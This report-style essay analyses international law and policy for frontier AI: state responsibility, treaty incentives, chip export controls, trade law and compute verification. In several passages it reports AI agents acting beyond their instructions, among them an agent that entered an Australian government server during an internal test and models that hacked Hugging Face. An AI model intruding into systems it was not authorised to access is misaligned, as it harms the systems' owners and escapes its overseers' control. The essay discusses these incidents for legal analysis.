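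Separate rules determine when a state is responsible for what a company does. The International Law Commission set out the main ones in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrong if conduct breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the law counts the conduct as the state's own. According to CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre that collects national positions on cyber law, Brazil stated in 2021 that the attribution rules are customary and apply to cyber operations.

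The conduct of the armed forces or an intelligence agency is the clearest case, as *Sovereignty, Intervention, and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* explains. A company's conduct is attributable mainly in three situations:

- The law gives the company governmental powers and it is using them, for instance to run border checks.
- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
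- The state afterwards acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

Owning a company does not make a state responsible for everything the company does, so the Emirati state would not answer for everything that its oil company ADNOC did with an AI model. Control is also hard to prove. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, yet in 1986 the International Court of Justice did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in question. An international criminal tribunal later accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, and Mačák (2016) revisits these tests for cyberspace. Under either test, OpenAI's conduct would not be attributed to the US government just because the government licensed the company or bought its models.

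If the US military itself ran an AI agent, the United States would probably be responsible for the agent's actions even if the agent exceeded its instructions, as it would be for a soldier who exceeded orders. The scholar Jaemin Lee considers this unsettled for systems that escape human control, but Verfassungsblog (2024), which quotes Lee, argues that the existing rules can handle them. The latter view seems better, because otherwise a state could avoid responsibility by delegating more to a machine.

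Attributing conduct to a state does not require proof of intent, though a particular obligation may. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) points out that intent may be almost impossible to reconstruct when an AI agent's behaviour results from its algorithms, training data and network conditions together. This favours rules based on a state's conduct rather than its intent.

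### When a state answers for its own carelessness

A state can be responsible for harm that a company causes from its territory, even if the company's conduct is not attributable to the state. In that case, the state has breached its own duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to stop serious harm to other states. Most arguments about this duty are based on three cases.

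In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a private smelter in Canada damaged crops and trees in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no country may let its territory be used to cause such injury in another, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had to ensure that the smelter limited its emissions, and owed compensation. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, which an outsider to an AI treaty would not have to do.

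In 1946, mines in Albanian waters hit two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known of them and had given no warning. The court inferred Albania's knowledge from circumstantial evidence, including its close watch on the channel. It allowed such inferences because a victim can rarely collect direct proof inside another state.

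In Pulp Mills, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on the river between them. The court held in 2010 that due diligence requires a state to pass suitable laws, enforce them and monitor private operators. The court also required an environmental impact assessment for any project that might cause significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform and consult Argentina, but that Argentina had not proved that the mill polluted the river unlawfully. It ordered no compensation.

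The court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is the most directly relevant to outsiders. The court found that every state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. An outsider that does not cooperate as a treaty member would has to show that its own policies meet this customary duty. If courts reasoned similarly about AI, China could stay out of the testing treaty but might have to explain why its precautions were adequate without it. Extending the reasoning to AI would be a large step, because the opinion builds on decades of environmental law and on a scientific consensus. Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no such consensus on extinction from AI.

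Governments disagree on whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but listed this among voluntary norms. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands consider due diligence a legal duty. Britain said in 2021 that states' description of the norm as non-binding shows that there is not yet a specific rule of customary law, and Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts.

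Supporters of a binding duty can argue that the rule in Corfu Channel concerns territory, so they need not prove a separate rule for each technology. This argument is fairly convincing when a government knows about an attack and can stop it, but less so for a duty to discover attacks, which could require constant surveillance of private networks.

### An agent in another government's computer

A real case for these rules arose in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics server during an internal test. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody has suggested the US government ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI apparently did not order it either. On that evidence, the intrusion is not attributable to the United States. Even if a US agency had commissioned the test, Australia would probably have to show that the agency instructed or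 controlled the intrusion, or at least the operation it was part of.

The United States itself violated Australia's sovereignty only if the agent's actions can be attributed to it, and Australia would also have to show a breach. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) takes two possible grounds for a breach from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of cyber law: infringement of territorial integrity and interference with inherently governmental functions. Disabling the system that pays medical benefits would probably meet the second. Gaining access to a statistics portal is a much weaker case, even though the agent could write files to the server.

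Some governments, notably Britain's, deny that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber intrusion can break. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) attributes the dispute to states' conflicting interests, because a binding rule would protect a state from foreign intrusions but also restrict its own operations abroad.

Due diligence is the more promising claim, but it has problems too. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion only on 11 August. Washington could hardly have stopped an intrusion that the company itself had not noticed, unless it had another source. Australia could argue that Washington should have known of the general danger. That argument would be stronger for an intrusion in December, after a summer of disclosures, than for one in June. In The Straits Times' *When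 rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, similarly said that foreseeability should be easier to prove in suits against companies now that such incidents have begun.

Australia could also argue that US law is inadequate. Weil observes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that the main American hacking statute covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission, a requirement that is hard to apply to an autonomous agent. A victim can sue for negligence but must prove what reasonable care means in testing a frontier model, while the developer holds most of the evidence. The United States could answer that due diligence requires reasonable laws, not a guaranteed remedy, and that American courts have not yet decided such a case.

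| Element | Position on the public evidence | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct attributable to the United States | Not met | Orders, contracts or messages showing that officials directed the intrusion |
| Breach of sovereignty | Disputed, both on whether the rule exists and on whether this intrusion was serious enough | Server logs showing what the agent changed or disrupted |
| Binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace | Disputed | Official statements and practice, especially from the United States and Australia |
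| US knowledge of the danger | Not shown for this intrusion; arguable for the general risk | Incident reports and warnings that officials received before June |
| Serious harm | Probably not met, since Australia has found no evidence of access to patient records | A full forensic investigation |
| Failure to take reasonable steps | Disputed | Records of what US authorities required, inspected and did after learning of the risk |

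Even identifying the developer can be difficult. After it was attacked, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events without learning which model was responsible, according to Weil, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. In Corfu Channel, the court could infer what Albania knew because Albania kept watch over its own waters. But a government that doesn't monitor its laboratories may know very little, so a rule based only on actual knowledge would reward it for not monitoring them.

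The location of the computers could complicate the case further. If the agent had run in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates would be the obvious state to owe due diligence, because the harm would have come from its territory. The United States might owe it too, because OpenAI makes its decisions there and the US government can give the company orders.

### Duties for developers through their states

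OpenAI could not close these gaps by joining a treaty itself, since the United Nations convention on treaties covers only agreements between states. Britain once argued that Iran's 1933 oil concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was both a contract and a treaty between the two governments. The International Court of Justice rejected this in 1952 because Britain was not a party to the contract. States can write a treaty that places duties directly on private people, as they have for war crimes, but the states still conclude the treaty.

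*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that legal work on compensation and responsibility for cross-border AI harm lags behind work on prevention. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A treaty could settle some of the disputed points for its parties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies. If Australia and the United States both joined a treaty with a similar clause for frontier AI, Australia would not have to prove that Washington had directed OpenAI's agent.

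The law of the sea offers a milder approach. A company that wants to mine the deep seabed under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The sponsor must adopt suitable laws and supervise the company. A sponsor that has done this is not liable for every breach by the company. A similar AI agreement might require a developer to have a sponsor before training a model above a compute threshold. The developer would then owe duties under both the sponsor's law and its own contract.

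The seabed model also shows how an outsider can try to bypass such a system. The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to speed up seabed-mining permits under American law, including for areas that the Authority regulates. Within days, the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied for a permit through its American subsidiary.

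## Trade, chips and market access as pressure on outsiders

China would break no law by staying out of a testing treaty, so the members would have to make joining worth more to it than staying out. They could refuse to sell it chips, close their markets to its AI products, or pay it to join. The pressure they need depends on why it stays out. It may stay out even if it has no objection to testing, because a state outside the treaty still benefits from the safety that members' testing provides.

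### Three members out of ten

The economist Scott Barrett used an abstract model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) to work out how many states would join a treaty that nobody can force on them.

Suppose ten identical states each have one AI laboratory. A state that shows restraint, for instance by holding back untested models, loses 5 through lost business and delay. Its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. If *k* states show restraint, each of them gets 2*k* − 5 and each of the others gets 2*k*. Full restraint gives every state 15, and no restraint gives them all 0. But whatever the others do, a single state gains 3 by dropping out, because it avoids the loss of 5 and gives up only 2 in benefit.

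A treaty can overcome this only if leaving has consequences. In Barrett's model, the members decide together whether restraint still benefits them as a group. Two members would get −1 each from restraint, so they would abandon it. In a treaty of three, each member gets 1. A member would get 0 by leaving, because the other two would then abandon restraint, so it stays. In a treaty of four, each member gets 3, but a member would get 6 by leaving, because the other three would continue.

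| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | No outsiders | 18 |

The stable treaty therefore has three members. Together the ten states get 45, less than a third of the 150 they would get under full restraint. The seven outsiders do better than the three members.

If the members of a ten-state treaty threatened to abandon restraint should any state leave, a state thinking of leaving would not believe them, because carrying out the threat would reduce the payoff to each of the nine remaining members from 13 to 0. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the states that have to carry it out would still want to when the time came, both individually and as a group.

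He also found that participation is nearly universal only when there is little to gain. If restraint cost 17 instead of 5, nine of the ten states would join, but full restraint would be worth only 3 to each. In the basic case, a strong habit of obeying treaties does not help, because a state that always complies with the treaties it joins can still decline to join this one.

Staying out of the treaty is worth 3 more than joining, so a penalty of at least 3 on each outsider makes full membership stable. Once everyone has joined, no one is penalised. A benefit reserved for members also offsets the gain from staying out, so the treaty could combine a penalty of 1 with a benefit of 2.

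### What the model leaves out

Barrett assumes that states are alike but acknowledges that real ones are not. Of his assumptions, this one fails most clearly for frontier AI, because most states have no laboratory for a treaty to restrain. Eight such states would give up very little by joining a treaty and would add almost nothing to safety.

The concentration of laboratories could also make agreement easier. Suppose only the United States and China have laboratories, and each country's restraint is worth 4 to itself and 4 to the other. If both show restraint, each gains 8 and loses 5, for a net gain of 3. If either leaves, the other would get −1 by continuing alone, so it stops too and both get 0. A two-state treaty is then stable without any penalty. If each country's restraint is worth only 2 to each of them, as in the original example, each loses 1 when both show restraint. The other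 eight states would gain 4 each, so they would have good reason to pay the two to do it.

This example also treats penalties as harmless to the members that impose them, whereas a chip ban reduces American companies' sales and can provoke retaliation. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which American manufacturers need. Suppose each of the nine remaining members loses 1 by punishing a state that has left. Each member's payoff falls from 13 to 12 but would return to 15 if the state came back, so a short punishment is worthwhile. If the outsider can hold out for years, the members may well give up first.

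The calculation is also too simple for AI because every state's restraint adds the same amount. One outsider that released a model able to help design a pathogen could undo much of what the other nine had achieved. An outsider might also value the lead it would gain over states that slowed down, and if that lead were worth 10, the penalty would have to be 13.

### Trade bans, delays and money in the Montreal Protocol

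The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty to have overcome this problem. It bans parties from trading those chemicals, or products containing them, with non-parties. Barrett (2008) reports in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a further ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them proved impracticable.

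Developing countries with low consumption got a ten-year grace period but had to reach the same final limits as rich countries. From 1990, rich countries paid into a fund to cover poorer parties' compliance costs. By July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion, less than a tenth of the reported cost of the Stargate data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

Unlike the fixed penalty of 3, a trade ban grows harsher as more states join. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) present a later model by Barrett with this feature. If a member and an outsider in the ten-state example each lose 1 when they stop trading with each other, then with five members in the treaty, the next state gets 3 by joining and 5 by staying out. With seven members, it gets 9 by joining and 7 by staying out. With six, the tipping point, both choices give 6. A treaty that grows past six members will attract the remaining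 states, while a smaller one will struggle to keep its members.

Only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included the United States, Japan and the other major producers, according to *An International Climate Success Story* by the Climate Leadership Council, an advocacy group. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, counted 170 parties, and membership became universal in 2009.

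The trade ban, the fund and the grace period operated together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Barrett argues that the threat of a trade ban changed behaviour, though members never had to impose one. He considers the threat credible because a ban would have served members' own interests by stopping production from moving to outsiders. South Korea, an exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992 and is the usual example of the ban's effect. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, soon after the parties agreed on the fund, which suggests that money mattered more to them. The grace period made joining cheaper, but nobody has shown that it would have been enough alone.

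Ozone depletion was also an unusually easy problem to solve. Barrett notes that substitutes were fairly cheap, that the damage included deaths from skin cancer, and that the companies making the old chemicals were well placed to sell the substitutes. OpenAI has no comparable safe product to sell in place of a frontier model.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added a group of greenhouse gases to the Montreal Protocol. Its trade ban required at least 70 ratifications and applies only from 2033, which gives governments time to join first. *How to enforce climate agreements with trade measures*, a commentary by Barrett and two colleagues in the Oman Observer, argues that this design made ratification in every country's interest. They want to use the same design in other industries, starting with aluminium.

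A treaty can have many members and still achieve little. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* explains that stable treaties have at most three members in the basic models of environmental treaties. Adding international trade to the model can make stable treaties much larger, but according to the paper, larger treaties do not necessarily cut total emissions more.

### How the Financial Action Task Force lists states

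Pressure can also come from private companies. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but with its regional partners it assesses some 200 jurisdictions. It publishes a list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, often called the grey list, and a shorter list of those it considers high-risk. Most governments on these lists never joined the task force, but nearly all belong to a regional body that has accepted its standards.

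Nauru, a Pacific island state, had licensed hundreds of offshore banks that existed only on paper. The task force listed it in 2000 and called for countermeasures the next year. Nauru abolished the banks and came off the list in 2005. The United Arab Emirates, which is not itself a member of the task force but belongs to an organisation that is, was on the grey list from 2022 to 2024. It left after tightening supervision and imposing more penalties.

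Banks respond to the lists by checking customers from listed countries more closely or refusing them, partly because their own regulators expect it. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. This large effect is hard to separate from the effects of the weak financial supervision that led to the listing. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries became more likely to adopt the laws on terrorist financing that the task force wanted, though adoption does not prove that police and prosecutors use those laws. Listing has done little to change North Korea, which was already largely cut off from international banking.

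A similar list for AI might lead cloud companies, insurers and investors to avoid laboratories in states that allowed untested releases. It would work only if those companies faced consequences for ignoring it. Regulators can fine banks for handling dirty money, but no such rule applies today to an insurer that covers a data centre in a listed state. The assessors would also need a shared standard for supervising laboratories, and governments have not agreed on one.

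### The American rule of November 2026

The United States already uses chips to put pressure on other countries, without any treaty on AI safety. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in data centres elsewhere, and according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of their largest importers.

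The Commerce Department's new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026) is meant to close that route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a Malaysian data centre starts renting them to Alibaba to train a frontier model, the data centre may need a licence, even if it bought the chips for something else.

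The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, a figure it credits to TechCrunch. At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier for the 10,000-chip training run, 750 chips would take about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk:

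10^25 ÷ (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds

The limit therefore allows ordinary business computing but would make training a frontier model very slow. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that are networked to work as one. A company that rented 700 chips in each of several countries would normally have to network them for a joint training run, and the chips would then be counted together.

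The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, will review licence applications case by case. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for shopping and social media are exempt, so Alibaba could rent the chips to recommend products to its customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in these countries if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a licence requirement also applies to the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

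The official text also warns that the Commerce Department will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, tighten their access to chips or lower their status in the export-control system. Malaysia had already agreed, in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade it signed with the United States in October 2025, to align with American export controls. But the warning also covers countries that made no such promise, so they too could lose sales of unrelated goods. Shortly before the rule was published, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. He may have known that a rule was coming.

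The rule gives Washington some information as well as control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a guide for companies, advises exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

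American companies or their customers may challenge the rule in court. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the bureau may still change it.

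### Keeping a lead or asking for safety

A chip control can encourage safer conduct only if the target can get it lifted by acting more safely. The November rule applies to DeepSeek because the company is Chinese, and would apply in the same way however good its safety tests were. Officials could consider those tests when reviewing a licence application, but the rule guarantees no reward for them.

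Its aims overlap with safety. The official text mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, along with espionage and the theft of algorithms. But it treats these as dangers from particular countries rather than from untested models.

In its January 2026 rule on exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) states the competitive purpose more openly, citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority" even as it moves sales of some chips to case-by-case review. At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, including customer screening by the buyer and independent testing in the United States. The testing covers the chip's performance and security, not the models that a Chinese laboratory might train on it.

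President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was slightly closer to a conditional offer. It would have made licences depend partly on "the security requirements agreed to by the recipient" (quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026), which were mainly meant to keep chips and model files from being stolen or diverted. The government never enforced the rule, and the November text formally repeals it.

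A treaty could tie export controls to safety. For example, the United States might license the sale of 10,000 chips to Alibaba if China joined and let evaluators test whether a model trained on them could help someone make biological weapons. The licence would lapse if China blocked the tests. China would then have something to gain from joining, but much less if it expected Washington to keep the controls anyway.

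The United States benefits from restricting China's access to chips because this helps it keep its lead in AI. That makes its threat to impose restrictions more credible, but it also makes a promise to lift them if China joins a treaty harder to believe. Members of the Montreal Protocol gained from restricting trade with outsiders, but they gained even more when outsiders joined. The United States, by contrast, might prefer to keep China weaker even if that means China stays outside the treaty.

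### Who holds the levers, and for how long

No treaty organisation controls any of these forms of pressure. The United States has the most power over chips because the American company Nvidia designs them and American law claims jurisdiction over many chips made abroad with American technology. Taiwan makes the chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and South Korea supplies much of the memory. If the United States stayed out of a safety treaty, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory withhold these supplies from American laboratories. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and would be very unlikely to try.

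| Lever | Who holds it | What weakens it | Position under trade law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Mainly the United States, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Domestic chips, smuggling and more efficient training | Normally conflicts with the rule against export restrictions, unless the security exception applies |
| Remote access to computing | The United States through its chips, and the state where the data centre is | Domestic chips, hidden customers, and data centres that use no American technology | Depends partly on each state's commitments on services; a security exception is available |
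| Consumer markets | The EU, the United States, China, India and other large markets | Open-weight models, and customers elsewhere | Easier to defend if everyone faces the same tests |

Chip controls put less pressure on a country as its own chips improve. In 2025 Huawei offered a system of 384 of its own chips that, by outside estimates, had more raw computing power than Nvidia's leading 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity. A country with plenty of electricity can accept the higher consumption. The controls still put pressure on a country that cannot produce enough chips, or enough of the fast memory they need, but outsiders have little reliable information about China's production of either. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so Beijing seems willing to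 go without some foreign chips to help its own industry.

Suppose that a ban on foreign chips lowers an outsider's payoff by 5 in the first year, on the scale of Barrett's example, and that domestic production reduces the loss by a fifth each year. The loss falls to 4 in the second year, 3.2 in the third and about 2.6 in the fourth, when the outsider is again better off staying out. The rate is invented, and a new generation of foreign chips could increase the loss again. But the members would have to offer terms the outsider could accept while the loss was still large enough to make joining worthwhile, and the ban itself gives the outsider a reason to make more chips.

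Access to rented computing is easier to adjust than chip sales. The United States cannot recall a chip that a laboratory in Shanghai already owns, but a data centre operator in Abu Dhabi can close a customer's account within minutes and restore it after an inspection. Rental therefore suits a bargain that makes access conditional. Enforcing such a bargain requires the Emirates' cooperation and someone who can identify the real customer behind a shell company. This form of pressure, too, weakens as Chinese chips improve.

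More states have some power over consumer markets than over chip supplies, and the EU can already restrict a developer's model. That power matters more to OpenAI, which wants European subscribers, than to a company that earns most of its money in China. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the model's weights. Closing a market also hurts its own businesses more if the outsider's models are the best or the cheapest.

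### What trade law allows

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, generally bars members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) from restricting exports through bans or licences. It also bars them from treating one member's goods worse than another's. A member that requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia but not to Germany therefore needs to rely on one of the treaty's exceptions.

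The United States relies on Article XXI, which lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations. These include an emergency in international relations and trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The United States maintains that only the state concerned can judge whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 one panel accepted Russia's security defence in a dispute with Ukraine, but only after examining whether there was an emergency. In 2022 panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

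Chips fit the exception better than steel does, because the same chips can train a shopping assistant or guide a weapon. If the United States restricted imports of Malaysian furniture because Malaysia had let a data centre evade the November rule, the restrictions would be much harder to justify. Furniture has no military use, and the United States would have to show that the evasion had caused an emergency in its relations with Malaysia.

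A WTO ruling might not change anything. The United States appealed the steel decisions to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the US government blocked the appointment of its judges. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, but the complaint remained in consultations for a long time.

The more useful precedent for a safety treaty is the United States' ban on shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to keep sea turtles from drowning in their nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's goal but rejected how it was applied, because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, and had demanded essentially its own methods. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes and offered talks to the Asian countries that had complained.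 The Appellate Body upheld the revised policy in 2001.

Members of an AI treaty could follow the same approach by refusing products that run on untested models, accepting an outsider's tests if they were as good as the members' own, and inviting every affected state to negotiate. A ban on all AI products from non-members, tested or not, would be harder to defend. Most AI services fall under a separate agreement on services. It has similar exceptions for protecting life and security, but each state's duties under it also depend on which markets the state has agreed to open. Members could agree in the treaty not to bring trade complaints against one another, but outsiders could still bring them.

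### A safety club or a cartel?

Outsiders may conclude that a group of rich states is using safety as a pretext to keep a valuable technology to itself. China's ambassador made much the same complaint at the Security Council in September. Writing about climate policy, Barrett warned that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and could start a trade war. Someone has to decide what each country ought to do and how to punish those that don't comply, and the countries facing punishment will want a say.

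The history of nuclear trade gives outsiders some reason for suspicion. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Many developing countries regarded it as a cartel. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the group exempted India from its central condition, although India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that had accepted the treaty's limits in return for civilian technology could see that India, with American backing, had gained much of the same benefit without accepting those limits.

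Supporters of a club can reply that it is not a cartel if anyone who meets published conditions can join, since a safety treaty, unlike a cartel, gains when outsiders come in. On that view, the conditions should concern conduct, such as testing models and admitting inspectors, and a state that meets them should get chips without further bargaining. The Council of Europe's convention falls short of this because a single party can veto an invitation to Ghana. The November rule falls much further short because a Chinese company cannot qualify by changing how it trains its models.

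Open membership will mean little to Ghana unless joining brings some benefit. The Montreal Protocol's fund provided one, and sharing was easy because nobody lost an advantage when India started making ozone-safe refrigerators. AI is harder to share because a chip that Ghana uses for medical research could also train a dangerous model, and governments that value their lead will not want to give it away. They could more safely offer subsidised access to tested models, help with defending hospitals against cyberattacks, or time on computers in another country. But a supplier can withdraw any of these during an unrelated quarrel. To prevent this, the treaty would have to let the supplier cut Ghana off only for breaching the safety rules, and let someone other than the supplier decide whether a breach had occurred.

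## Verification when access is unequal

Judging whether a state has broken safety rules requires evidence of what happened inside it, and some states give outsiders much more access than others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked with this inequality for decades. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. They have much wider rights in Germany than in the United States because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspection only of members without nuclear weapons.

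### What nuclear inspectors can conclude

| Agreement | Examples | What inspectors can examine | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards | Egypt | All nuclear material in peaceful use, mostly at sites the state has declared | The declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive safeguards with an Additional Protocol | Germany, Japan | The same, plus uranium mines, research, equipment factories and other places at short notice | All the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, if the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities |
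| Voluntary offer | Britain, China, France, Russia, United States | Facilities that the agency selects from a list the state draws up | Material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, unless the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |
| Item-specific | India, Israel, Pakistan | Named facilities, equipment and material | Those items stayed in peaceful use |

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements. Seals and cameras show whether anyone moved the material between visits. The IAEA looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what someone would need for a first bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

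Nuclear inspections work much better for material a state has declared than for material it hasn't. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a weapons programme in other buildings on the site. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA's members drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for tiny particles of enriched uranium. Even with the protocol in force, the agency can take years to conclude that a state has no undeclared material. In the mid-2020s it reached that conclusion for just over 70 states, roughly half of those with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol.

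Refusing an inspection can be evidence too. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste sites. When the agency asked to inspect those sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never learned how much plutonium it had, but they could report to the Security Council that its declaration did not match the evidence.

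If the United States took a facility off its voluntary list of nuclear sites open to inspection, this would not suggest that it was breaking a commitment, since it never promised to keep the facility open or to give up nuclear weapons. An AI treaty might bind the United States and China to the same limits but let each choose which data centres to open to inspection. The limits would still apply in the closed data centres, but nobody could check whether they were being followed.

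### Evidence about chips and computing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, considers rules on using thousands of AI chips for months at a time. It separates declared computing, which verifiers check for accuracy, from undeclared computing, which they first have to find.

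The table draws on both reports. Whose consent a method needs depends mainly on who controls the chips, the building or the staff.

| Method | What goes in | What it can show | How ready it is | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Owners' reports of their chips, data centres, training runs and tests | What a party claims, so that others can check it | A chip register could start within a year | The reporting state, which must order companies to report |
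| Chip tracking | Factory and sales records, and later signals from the chips | Where chips are and who owns them | Records are feasible now; secure signals need years of development | States that make the chips and states that receive them |
| Inspections | Visits, counts of a random sample of chips, and cameras | Whether declared chips are still in place | Technically ready, politically hard | The host state |
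| Hardware records | Logs from the chips or from devices attached to them | Which code and model the chips ran | Some security features exist; none has proved itself against a determined state | Chip designers, owners and the host state |
| Workload checks | Power readings, network data and repeats of sample tasks | Whether the declared work accounts for the computing used | Unsolved technical problems | Both sides, who must trust the same equipment |
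| Whistleblowers and interviews | Testimony from staff | Almost any breach that staff know about | Could start soon; effect uncertain | The staff, and the state for legal protection and interviews |
| Intelligence | Satellite images, intercepted messages and informants | Hidden sites and false declarations | Already in use; effect uncertain | Nobody |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory. Searching for buildings is harder because there are tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, and several small ones can work together on one training run. Both approaches are complicated by the millions of chips already sold, for which, as far as they knew, nobody had kept a central record.

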